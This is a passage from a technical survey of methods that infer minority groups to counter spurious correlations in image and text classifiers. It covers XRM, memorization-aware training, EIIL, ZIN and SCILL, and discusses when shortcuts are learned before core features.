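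You et al. then fine-tuned the network to produce similar features with and without its critical neurons. This raised worst-group accuracy from 64.0 to 80.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 47.0 to 57.8 per cent on CelebA. But the gain on Waterbirds was 1.9 points when fine-tuning began at epoch 30, 16.9 at epoch 40 and 9.7 at epoch 50, so a method based on memorization can evidently still depend on timing.

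### Cross-risk minimisation

Feldman's score compares a model that has trained on an example with one that has not. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, get the second kind of prediction for every example by training two networks, each on half the data. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one network, or twin, on each. Every example is then held out from one of the twins.
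2. At each training step, look at the prediction for each example from the twin that does not train on it. If that twin gives its preferred class a probability of $p$, replace the example's label with that class with probability
$$\Big(p-\frac1K\Big)\frac{K}{K-1},$$
where $K$ is the number of classes.
3. Train to convergence. Repeat with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the pair of twins that ends with the most changed labels.
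4. Mark an example as minority if either twin's final prediction differs from its original label.

The last step, the cross-mistake rule, divides each class into two inferred groups. Group DRO or a similar method then trains the final model on these groups with the original labels. The rule also works on validation examples, which neither twin has trained on, so the final model can be tuned without group labels.

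With two classes, the probability in step 2 is $2p-1$, which is 0 for a pure guess and 0.8 for a prediction made with 90 per cent confidence. If the held-out twin agrees with the label, the replacement changes nothing.

The method changes labels because two ordinary networks would classify too many minority birds correctly. Standard training gets a worst-group accuracy of about 62 per cent on Waterbirds, so ordinary twins would be right about roughly half of the minority birds they had not seen, and the cross-mistake rule would miss many of them. With label changes, if one twin classifies a held-out waterbird on land as a landbird with 90 per cent confidence, the bird's label probably changes to "landbird". The other twin then trains on one more landbird on land instead of an exception that it would have to memorize. As the exceptions disappear, both twins rely more on the background and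 change more labels. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber, and found that the method needed both the held-out halves and the label changes.

On Waterbirds, nearly all the changed labels belonged to minority birds, and the cross-mistake rule marked no landbirds on land. The twins' loss gives the two classes equal weight, which probably helps avoid the class imbalance in Just Train Twice's error set.

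Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the cost of early stopping on Waterbirds. With the best possible stopping point for the first model, earlier methods reached 79 per cent on the worst group, and without early stopping they reached 68. XRM followed by Group DRO reached 87. The table gives their worst-group accuracies on the four standard datasets:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
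|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 76.2% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 58.9% |
| BAM | None | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 80.5% |

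XRM does as well as true group labels on average, while Just Train Twice loses 17 points when the validation set has no group labels. But some of the comparisons are less favourable to XRM than they look. Liu and colleagues' results for Group DRO on Waterbirds and Just Train Twice on CivilComments are both about five points higher than the ones compared here. BAM, which gives each example an extra variable to absorb shortcuts that the model learns quickly, is only 0.6 points behind XRM. A method that exploits early learning can therefore do nearly as well as XRM without group labels.

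On the image datasets other than the coloured digits, XRM also limits each twin to a linear classifier trained on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50. This leaves much less room for memorization than training the whole network would, which may be part of why the twins don't need early stopping.

Pezeshki and colleagues also tested stacked images in which the shortcut was a handwritten digit that matched the label 99 per cent of the time. XRM with Group DRO reached 86.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group when the core feature was clothing and 68.8 per cent when it was cars and trucks, close to the 85.3 and 69.4 per cent reached with true groups. Digits are an easy shortcut, however. Qiu, Kuang and Goel saw group inference fail on stacked images in which cars and trucks were the shortcut. Testing XRM on those images would show more about whether it needs a large difference in difficulty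 between the shortcut and the core feature.

### Memorization-aware training

XRM turns the twins' predictions into a yes-or-no mark for each example. Memorization-aware training (MAT), the method that Bayat and colleagues propose, uses their probabilities directly. It adds the logarithm of the held-out probabilities to the new network's outputs during training, so the loss for an example is

$$-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_i)+\log\bar p(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)_{y_i}.$$

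Here $f$ is the new network, softmax turns outputs into probabilities, and $\bar p$ is the held-out prediction after calibration. Calibration replaces the twins' confidence with how often each label occurs with each of their predictions.

Suppose the twins rely entirely on the background in Waterbirds. They classify all 3,554 birds on land as landbirds, but 56 are waterbirds, so the calibrated probability of "waterbird" on land is 1.6 per cent. If the new network starts with equal outputs for the two classes, the loss is 4.15 for a waterbird on land and 0.016 for a landbird on land. The total gradients on the output from the 56 waterbirds and the 3,498 landbirds then have opposite signs and equal size, $56\times0.984\approx 3{,}498\times0.016\approx55$. The gradients also cancel on water. At the start of training, the network can therefore reduce its loss by learning about the bird but not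 by learning about the background.

Without group labels, MAT matched XRM with Group DRO on Waterbirds, at 88.1 per cent, and was slightly better on CelebA (89.9 against 89.1) and MultiNLI (73.0 against 72.1). It was worse on CivilComments (68.1 against 72.2). MAT also lowered the estimated memorization scores on Waterbirds and made them similar across groups, as one would expect if the network no longer fitted birds from minority groups as exceptions.

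Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the outputs is more robust than reweighting the examples. In a small logistic regression, reweighting changed the path of training but not the final classifier, while a shift led to a different classifier. That shift grew with the size of the weights, however, whereas MAT's shift is fixed for each example. Once a network is confident, adding a fixed amount $\delta$ to an example's margin multiplies its loss by about $e^{-\delta}$, which amounts to reweighting it. The regression result therefore doesn't show that MAT can do without early stopping. In their experiments, they did stop training early, based on worst-group accuracy on the validation set, using either true or inferred groups.

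### Blurring the input

Kumar proposes a much simpler test in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. If a network fits an example through that example's individual details, its prediction should change when those details are removed. Kumar blurs each training image and checks whether a converged network's prediction changes. The blur covers about a tenth of the image's width, enough to remove fine detail but not coarse shapes and colours. The test needs only two predictions per image and no choice of stopping epoch or threshold.

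| Group | Training examples | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 169 of the 240 minority examples and 293 majority examples, most of them landbirds on land. Kumar then divided each class into images that changed and images that didn't, and trained a new network, sampling the four sets equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 for the same procedure with true group labels. By the counts in the table, this sampling makes waterbirds about 24 per cent of the pictures on land and 81 per cent of those on water, so the background is still informative, but much less so than in the original data.

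Kumar ran the experiment on one dataset with one random seed, did not try other blur sizes and did not compare the test with published methods under the same conditions.

The results also don't quite fit the memorization explanation. Judging by test accuracy, networks memorize about 22 per cent of the landbirds on water, yet blurring changed 71 per cent of the predictions in that group. Many of those changes must involve birds that the network would have recognised without training on them. The predictions more likely changed because blurring removes beaks and feathers but leaves forest and water intact. An image of a landbird on water then keeps only the evidence for the wrong answer, whether the network had memorized the bird or recognised it. If so, the test finds images whose coarse features conflict with the label. It would probably fail if the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a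 small metal token in a chest X-ray, because blurring would remove the shortcut and change the predictions for the majority instead.

### Why the shortcut still has to be easier

XRM does not need an epoch at which the network has learned the shortcut and little else. But a twin's mistakes on the other twin's half of the data show only which examples don't fit the rule it learned. Those mistakes identify the minority if the rule is the shortcut, but if the twins learn the core feature instead, their mistakes will be on unusual birds, poor photographs and mislabeled images.

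XRM's twin networks learn the shortcut when it is easier than the core feature, and the label changes then strengthen whichever rule the networks started with. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge this. They justify the label changes by saying shortcuts are often easier and faster to learn, and they recommend XRM when the aim is to ignore the feature the network learns fastest. When they made colour the core feature and digit shape the shortcut, XRM with Group DRO scored 40 per cent, while standard training scored 75 per cent.

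*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* makes the same dependence explicit. Because memorization scores take a lot of computation, it uses an example's total loss over all epochs instead. It argues that any score that rises with the loss mainly reflects the shortcut, but only under the same condition on strength and correlation that lets early errors reveal the minority. So these methods don't depend on catching the network at the right time, but they still assume that the shortcut is easier to learn.

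### Wrong labels and very small groups

A network must also memorize a mislabelled example to predict its assigned label, as *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) points out. The survey *SoK* (2023) adds that high scores can't distinguish mislabelled examples from rare but useful ones. Held-out mistakes can't distinguish them either. Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, an earlier method that also trains two networks on separate halves of the data, treats confident held-out mistakes as a sign of wrong labels.

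Even a small error rate could matter for the smallest group. If annotators mislabelled 1 per cent of the landbirds on land as waterbirds, the data would contain 35 false waterbirds on land next to the 56 real ones. Twins that relied on the background would mark both kinds, and nearly 40 per cent of that inferred group would be mislabelled. At 1.6 per cent, half of the group would be mislabelled, and Group DRO would give it a large weight.

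XRM coped with many wrong labels on coloured digits. The digit's shape agreed with the label in only 75 per cent of the training examples, yet XRM with Group DRO reached 71 per cent accuracy, close to the maximum of 75. But in that dataset each digit's colour depends on its final label, errors included, so wrong labels are equally common in the majority and the minority. When people label existing photographs, the background is unrelated to their mistakes. Mislabelling a majority bird then makes it look like an exception, so wrong labels are concentrated among the examples that the method marks.

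A group of four or five examples is hard to learn from even when its labels are right. The cross-mistake rule can still find all of the examples, since each twin classifies the ones it wasn't trained on. But Group DRO would then have to learn the core feature from those few pictures, and a large network can memorize them however heavily they are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues had to regularize their network to get any benefit from true group labels, and inferred labels don't remove that need.

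With so few examples, memorization may be the best option. Feldman argues that near-optimal accuracy can require memorizing labels that seem useless, because a dataset often contains too few examples of a rare type for a model to learn a general rule. If only one training picture shows a particular species of duck, memorizing that picture may be the only way to recognise the next duck of that species. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that this argument is in tension with FairDropout, which discards what the network has stored about individual examples, including useful ones.

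## The case that training data alone cannot identify the shortcut

The methods described so far divide the training examples using inputs, labels and networks trained on them. Lin and colleagues argue that this information alone cannot identify the shortcut. The same training data can arise whether colour is the shortcut or the core feature, so a method that uses only the data has to treat both cases the same way.

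### Two worlds with the same training data

Their example uses handwritten digits in red or green, with two possible labels. The digit's shape matches the label in 75 per cent of the images and the colour matches it in 85 per cent:

| Which features match the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

In the first world, shape is the core feature and determines the label, except that a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. The colour matches the resulting label in 80 per cent of one half of the data and 90 per cent of the other half. In the second world, colour is the core feature and 15 per cent of the labels are flipped. The shape matches the resulting label in 80 per cent of one half and 70 per cent of the other. Pooling the two halves gives the table above in both worlds.

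Researchers call such halves environments, or parts of the data collected under different conditions. Someone who knew which half each image came from could see that only colour changes its relation to the label in the first world, and only shape in the second. Pooling the halves removes that information. Nam and colleagues also swapped colour and digit, but did so by changing the labels, so their networks trained on different data in each direction.

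In the first world, the minority is the 15 per cent of images whose colour doesn't match the label. In the second, it is the 25 per cent whose shape doesn't match. The two minorities share 3.75 per cent of all images. A group inference method that uses only inputs and labels must return the same groups in both worlds, apart from random variation, so it is wrong in at least one of them. If it finds the first minority perfectly, the images it selects include 15 per cent of the second minority, the same share that a random selection of that size would include on average.

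Lin and colleagues trained several methods in both worlds and tested them on images where the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, received the true halves. EIIL, which searches for a revealing split of the data, had to infer its own split.

| Method | Test accuracy, colour is the shortcut | Test accuracy, shape is the shortcut |
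|---|---|---|
| Training on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true halves | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on shape in both worlds. Its training accuracy was 72.5 per cent in the first and 74.0 per cent in the second, so a reader could not tell from these figures that one of the two classifiers is useless.

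The flipped labels make this example more symmetrical than Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label exactly and the background matches it 95 per cent of the time. Someone who assumes that the core feature has no exceptions could rule out the background in Waterbirds. But that is also an assumption about the world, because the same pictures and labels could come from a task of naming the background, in which 5 per cent of the labels are wrong and the bird always matches the label.

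### Why the roles can always be exchanged

The general theorem rests on a simple fact about probabilities. For a core feature $v$, a shortcut $s$ and a label $y$,

$$P(v)\,P(y\mid v)\,P(s\mid v,y)=P(s)\,P(y\mid s)\,P(v\mid s,y),$$

because both sides equal $P(v,s,y)$. The left side describes a world that generates the core feature first, then the label, then the shortcut. The right side describes one that starts with the shortcut and lets it determine the label, with some noise. Lin and colleagues construct the second process explicitly and show that it produces exactly the same inputs and labels. More data or a larger network can't help, since the two distributions don't differ at all.

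Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, proved a similar result for graph data, such as molecules. In their example, the core feature matches the label 80 per cent of the time in each of two environments, while the shortcut matches it 90 per cent of the time in one and 70 per cent in the other. When the two environments are pooled, both features match the label 80 per cent of the time, and nothing distinguishes them.

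### What extra information has to provide

Lin and colleagues propose using an additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which somebody took each photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments according to $Z$. It solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\;R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

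Here $\Phi$ selects features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the overall loss and $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$. The bracket measures how much an environment would gain from its own classifier. When the first world is split into its true halves, this gain is zero if $\Phi$ selects shape but positive if $\Phi$ selects colour, because colour predicts the label more reliably in one half than in the other.

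Write $H(y\mid\cdot)$ for the lowest loss that any classifier can achieve with the given information. ZIN provably finds the core features, under some technical assumptions, if $Z$ meets two conditions:

1. **The core features stay stable.** For every split $\rho$, $H(y\mid v,\rho(Z))=H(y\mid v)$.
2. **Every shortcut is unstable somewhere.** For each shortcut $s$ there is a split for which $H(y\mid s)-H(y\mid s,\rho(Z))$ is clearly above zero.

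Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN to work, though other methods may not need them. The first excludes any $Z$ that is a cause or an effect of the label, as well as splits based freely on inputs and labels. Such a split could put all waterbirds in one environment and all landbirds in the other, which would make even the bird's relation to the label appear to change.

A simulation shows the effect of each condition. The shortcut's reliability varied along one coordinate (north to south, say) but not the other. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.3 per cent with both coordinates as $Z$, 77.2 per cent with only the coordinate along which reliability varied, and 16.8 per cent with only the other. With the inputs and labels as $Z$, it was 58.9 per cent.

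ZIN used other annotations as $Z$ on photographs from CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiling and the shortcut was gender. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6 per cent with one annotation, the same as for standard training, and 67.3 per cent with seven. IRM with the true genders reached 75.0 per cent. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which presumably depends on whether a person is smiling and so breaks the first condition. The method seems to tolerate some violation of this condition, but a practitioner cannot check how much without knowing the core features.

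Knowing the true environments doesn't guarantee that a method can identify the core features. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that if the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment, the core features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. The paper also constructs cases in which exhaustive search would find the core feature from a moderate amount of data but no efficient algorithm can, assuming that a related search problem is computationally hard. This worst-case result may have little bearing on tasks such as classifying birds against misleading backgrounds.

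### Splitting the data against a reference model

EIIL, short for environment inference for invariant learning, tries to do without extra information. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, describe three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by standard training, and freeze it.
2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to each of two environments $e$, and adjust these probabilities to maximise
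$$\sum_{e}\left\|\nabla_{w}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\right\|_{w=1}.$$
3. Draw the environments from these probabilities and train a new model on them with IRM or Group DRO.

The number $w$ multiplies the reference model's outputs, so the gradient shows how much an environment's loss would fall if the model became more or less confident. Suppose the reference model uses only colour and is 85 per cent confident in the label associated with that colour. Its loss would fall if it were more confident on images where colour matches the label and far less confident on the rest. These effects cancel in the pooled data, but putting the two kinds of image in separate environments makes both gradients large.

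Creager and colleagues prove that, when the reference model uses only the shortcut, this split violates invariance as much as any split can. In the two original halves of the coloured digits, 80 and 90 per cent of red images have the label that red suggests, a difference of 10 points. In the ideal inferred environments, the difference is 100 points. This larger difference may be why EIIL slightly outperformed IRM, which used the original halves, by 68.4 to 65.5 per cent.

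On Waterbirds, EIIL with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3 to 78.7 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent when Group DRO used the true group labels. The reference model was trained for one epoch, and training it for longer gave worse results. Creager and colleagues suspect that the network concentrates on the background early in training, so in practice their method also relies on the assumption that shortcuts are learned first.

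The result on CivilComments is a less convincing success. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6 to 67.0 per cent, but the reference model selected on validation data gave every comment the same label, so the final model was Group DRO with classes as groups. Much the same happened with Just Train Twice on this dataset.

Creager and colleagues also varied the share of flipped labels in the coloured digits. With more than 20 per cent flipped, EIIL did at least as well as IRM did with the original halves. With less than 10 per cent flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did, standard training learned shape, and EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-written rule based only on colour, EIIL did well at every noise level. The splitting step therefore worked, but it needed a reference model that relied on the feature EIIL was meant to discard.

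### Falsity exposure and label balance

A reference model that relies entirely on shortcuts can still produce inadequate groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two necessary criteria for methods that look for features whose relation to the label is stable across inferred groups. The paper assumes that the core feature and the shortcut are independent among examples with the same label.

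The first criterion, falsity exposure, requires that if any part of the shortcut helps predict the label, its relationship to the label differs between groups. Formally, for any function $h(s)$ of the shortcut $s$, if $P(y\mid h(s),g)$ is the same in every group $g$, then $h(s)$ must carry no information about the label, so that $P(y\mid h(s))=P(y)$. If some $h(s)$ violates this criterion, the best classifier under the method's objective uses it alongside the core feature.

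Label balance requires the classes to occur in the same proportions in every group:

$$\frac{P(y\mid g)}{P(y'\mid g)}=\frac{P(y\mid g')}{P(y'\mid g')}.$$

If the classes have different base rates in the two groups, a classifier that uses only the core feature will appear unstable, because the same evidence should lead to different conclusions in each group. The base rates are almost identical in Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1 in the true majority group and 3.29 to 1 in the true minority group.

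On MNLI, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one of EIIL's inferred groups and 0.17 in the other. Given the same evidence from the core feature, the odds of the first label should therefore be about 17 times higher in one group than in the other. A method that requires the same prediction in both groups penalises a classifier that relies on the core feature, which is the classifier the method is meant to find.

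Falsity exposure fails when a dataset has two shortcuts of different strength. Chen, Xiong and colleagues show this with images of digits whose colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time and whose black patch is in the matching corner 70 per cent of the time. When the colour and patch correspond to different labels, a reference model that uses both predicts the label that matches the colour. Its errors are therefore the images whose colour does not match the label, regardless of where the patch is. Within each inferred group the patch still matches the label 70 per cent of the time, so it looks as stable as a core feature.

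The paper's own method, SCILL, keeps dividing the data by the reference model's output until that output no longer predicts the label within a group. It then reweights the examples to balance the labels. The table gives accuracy on test images where neither colour nor patch is informative. The best possible accuracy is about 75 per cent, because a quarter of the labels are flipped.

| Training | Settings chosen on data like the training set | Settings chosen on data like the test set |
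|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL groups | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Exact majority and minority groups | 50.7% | 63.9% |
| SCILL groups | 62.5% | 67.5% |

Exact majority and minority groups did no better than inferred ones, so the weakness lies in dividing the data into just those two groups. In an experiment on MNLI where the shortcut was word overlap between the two sentences, SCILL scored 69.1 per cent on a test set built to break that shortcut, against 65.4 for EIIL and 64.9 for standard training. But SCILL and EIIL both used a reference model trained on hand-made measures of word overlap, so somebody had already identified the shortcut. Group inference is supposed to work without that information.

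### The learned-first assumption as a bet

A defender of the learned-first assumption can accept the impossibility result and reply that the assumption supplies the missing information. In the two-worlds example, the only missing information is which of two features is unwanted, and under the assumption it is always the one that is easier to learn. Lin and colleagues largely agree, attributing the success of earlier methods to assumptions of this kind and asking researchers to state them openly. Another option is to keep several classifiers that rely on different features and choose among them later.

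On this view, groups can be inferred whenever the bet is right, so the important question is how often it is right. Compared with standard training, EIIL gained 53 points of accuracy in the world where its bet was right and lost 62 in the world where it was wrong. With gains and losses of that size, the bet would have to be right about 54 per cent of the time to improve accuracy on average. That figure depends on a test set that almost reverses the shortcut, and milder changes would alter both the gains and the losses.

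EIIL with a fully trained reference model seems to depend on the shortcut being the better predictor, which is different from its being easier to learn. In six simulations by Lin and colleagues with a shortcut that varied over time, EIIL had lower worst-case accuracy than standard training in only one (16.8 against 57.3 per cent). That was also the only one in which the core feature predicted the label clearly better than the shortcut did. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that how well features separate the labels does not reliably distinguish core from spurious ones. On some of its datasets, the spurious features separated the labels as well as the core features did, or better.

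Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest the weaker assumption that the same feature, either the core feature or the shortcut, correlates more strongly with the label in every environment. They write that this resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. The assumption does rule out Chen, Bian and colleagues' own example with two 80 per cent features. But in the coloured digits, colour is the stronger feature in both halves of both worlds, so both worlds satisfy the assumption and remain indistinguishable. A method also needs information about whether the stronger feature is the one to keep.

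Evidence from outside the training data can show whether a particular feature is a shortcut. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) assumes that the feature learned in training is spurious, but acknowledges that it could be the true feature or a mixture. It proposes testing the assumption in a validation environment and rejecting the feature if its relation to the label changes there. Validation examples with group labels serve a similar purpose. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to Just Train Twice as Liu and colleagues tuned it, using such labels, but it does apply to a version tuned without them.

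## When the core feature is the easier one

If the learned-first assumption relies on the shortcut being easier than the core feature, its value depends on how often that is true of real data. Nobody seems to have measured this. One obstacle is that a feature can be easy in one sense and hard in another.

### What makes a feature easy

Qiu, Kuang and Goel measure ease by the complexity of a rule, such as the number of entries in a parity function. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, use three other properties: how many training examples contain the feature, how large and central it is in the image, and how noisy it is. A metal token in a chest X-ray is simple and looks much the same every time, but it is small and usually off to one side. Signs of pneumonia are complex and variable, but they can cover much of the image. Since each feature is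 easier in some ways and harder in others, listing these properties isn't enough to determine which one a network will learn first.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

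Their synthetic data let them vary one without the other. Each example has a core value $z_c$ and a shortcut value $z_s$, which come from bell curves centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. Predictivity is the probability that the sign of the value matches the label, $\rho=\Pr(y=\mathrm{sign}(z))$, and it rises as the two centres move apart. The network receives only a mixture of the two values, spread over 100 numbers:

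$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the availability of the shortcut and the core feature. Doubling $\alpha_s$ doubles the shortcut's effect on the input without making it more predictive of the label.

Because the two values are correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier did. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear ones had little.

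For a very wide network with one hidden layer, and after several approximations, their theory gives a simple rule. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

$$\alpha_s\mu_s>\alpha_c\mu_c.$$

A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to $\mu=1.28$ and one of 0.85 to $\mu=1.04$, so a shortcut that is right 85 per cent of the time would need about 1.24 times the availability of the core feature. A shortcut that is right 60 per cent of the time would need about five times the core feature's availability. These numbers are probably rough, since the experiments on depth used an availability ratio of 64.

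By the same rule, a model always relies more on the core feature than on the shortcut when the core feature is both more predictive and more available. But the shortcut was at least as available as the core feature in every experiment, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often the core feature has the advantage in real data.

Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds images, with the bird's predictivity fixed at 0.99. As the background became more predictive, the networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, and they conclude that the background is more available. This argument treats reliance on a feature as evidence that the feature is easier, so it is circular in the same way as the work on malignant and benign biases. Their other manipulations are better evidence. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing its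 colour all raised accuracy on birds whose background suggested the wrong class.

### When the core feature catches up

The experiment with coloured backgrounds in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* shows how suddenly a shortcut can become harmful. Accuracy on unbiased test images fell by more than half when the correlation rose from 99.5 to 99.7 per cent, a difference of 20 fewer exceptions in every 10,000 training images. Assuming the network classified every digit with a matching colour correctly, its accuracy on the others fell from about 69 to 26 per cent. The paper gives no exact threshold, but the network evidently switched from relying mostly on shape to relying mostly on colour between those two correlation levels.

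That threshold doesn't apply to other datasets. At 99 per cent, this network was still fairly accurate, but the network Nam and colleagues trained on coloured digits already misclassified about half of the test images.

It is also doubtful that the order of learning changes at the threshold. The condition from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* multiplies the shortcut's strength by $2\alpha-1$, where $\alpha$ is the correlation strength, and this factor rises only from 0.990 to 0.994. The factor by which a learned shortcut slows core learning, $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ in the notation of Qiu, Kuang and Goel, falls by 40 per cent, from 0.020 to 0.012. Both formulas are for two classes, so they apply only loosely to ten digits. But they suggest that the network learns colour first on either side of the threshold, and that the correlation strength mainly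 determines whether shape catches up.

The clustering results fit this explanation. The paper's method groups the training images by clustering a first model's internal features, then trains a second model to ignore whatever distinguishes the clusters. The table compares clusters from epoch 10 with those from epoch 80, the end of training.

| Correlation strength | Standard training | Clusters from epoch 10 | Clusters from epoch 80 |
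|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 93.5% | 88.1% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 92.9% | 74.4% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 85.9% | 82.2% |
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 55.3% | 53.9% |

At 99.5 per cent, the early clusters raised accuracy by 21 points and the late ones by only 2. The first model had relied on colour early in training, then learned much more about shape. Even a fairly harmless shortcut can therefore produce a useful signal early in training, which gives some support to the learned-first assumption.

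### Noise and the training objective

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, study noise in the link between each feature and the label. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature can't explain, for example because annotators made mistakes. Spurious noise is the variation in the shortcut that has nothing to do with the label. If these have standard deviations $\eta_c$ and $\eta_s$, the best linear model for the training data puts a share

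$$\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

of its weight on the core feature and the rest on the shortcut. With equal noise, each gets half. If the core noise is twice as large, the core feature gets a fifth.

To test this on images, they flipped some of the labels in Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the bird in 5 per cent of the training images. They took a network pretrained on other photographs and retrained its last layer on data with balanced backgrounds, either before or after training the whole network on Waterbirds. With no flipped labels, training on Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. It began to lower accuracy once they flipped 6 per cent of the labels, and at 10 per cent it lowered it by 5.5 points. Poor labels can therefore lead a network to favour the shortcut over the core feature, even if the core feature's complexity and size in the image haven't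 changed.

The training objective also affects how quickly a model becomes confident about majority and minority examples. In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained language models on MNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Some models chose among all the classes, while others made a yes-or-no decision about a single class. The multi-class models became confident about majority examples more slowly than the yes-or-no models, and about minority examples sooner. This is useful in a final classifier but bad in an identification model. Jeon and colleagues suggest that competition between the classes causes the difference, since lowering the probability of one class must raise that of another.

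Their method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each class between the identification model and the final model. It scored 72.6 per cent on HANS, a test set built to break the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI, compared with 62.4 for standard training and 71.2 for the best earlier method without prior knowledge of the shortcut. The yes-or-no objective may explain only part of this gain, because the method also reweights examples. The method also slightly outperformed the best earlier method on a paraphrase task (58.1 against 57.4 per cent), even though that task has only two classes.

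The learning rate can also affect which feature a network relies on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* found that higher learning rates made networks use core features more, on both artificial and natural images. Liu and colleagues used a very low learning rate for their identification model on Waterbirds, which may therefore have helped it rely on the background.

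### Weak shortcuts in a few examples

A shortcut can do serious harm even when it is too weak to affect which examples the first model gets wrong. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs, using training data in which 10 per cent of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Accuracy on women with glasses fell considerably. But men with glasses were spread evenly between the easy and the hard training examples, so the first model's errors couldn't be used to identify them. This was still true when half the men wore glasses.

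The experiment isn't a clean test of weak shortcuts, because the group the model does badly on, women with glasses, is absent from the training data, so no error set could include it. A method could still have used a split between men with glasses and men without them, but the errors in this experiment didn't make that split possible.

Which examples carry the shortcut turned out to matter more than how many do. Mulchandani and Kim ranked the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by their error early in training. They then drew a line through 100 images of one class, only 0.2 per cent of the training set, and tested the network on images of another class with the same line:

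- When the line was in the 100 easiest images, the network learned it in the first few epochs but later stopped relying on it. It misclassified almost none of the test images.
- When the line was in the 100 hardest images, the network kept relying on it and misclassified almost all of them.

The same happened with text. They removed every MultiNLI example with a negation word, then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.42 per cent without the added word, 55.22 per cent when it was added to the easiest examples, and 1.04 per cent when it was added to the hardest.

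These results arguably support the idea that only easier shortcuts do harm. In a blurred picture of a dog, the line is easier to use than the dog, while in a clear picture the network can do without the line. If so, the relative ease of the two features varies between examples, and no single order of learning holds for the whole dataset. The easy images with the line also show that a network can learn a shortcut first without lasting harm.

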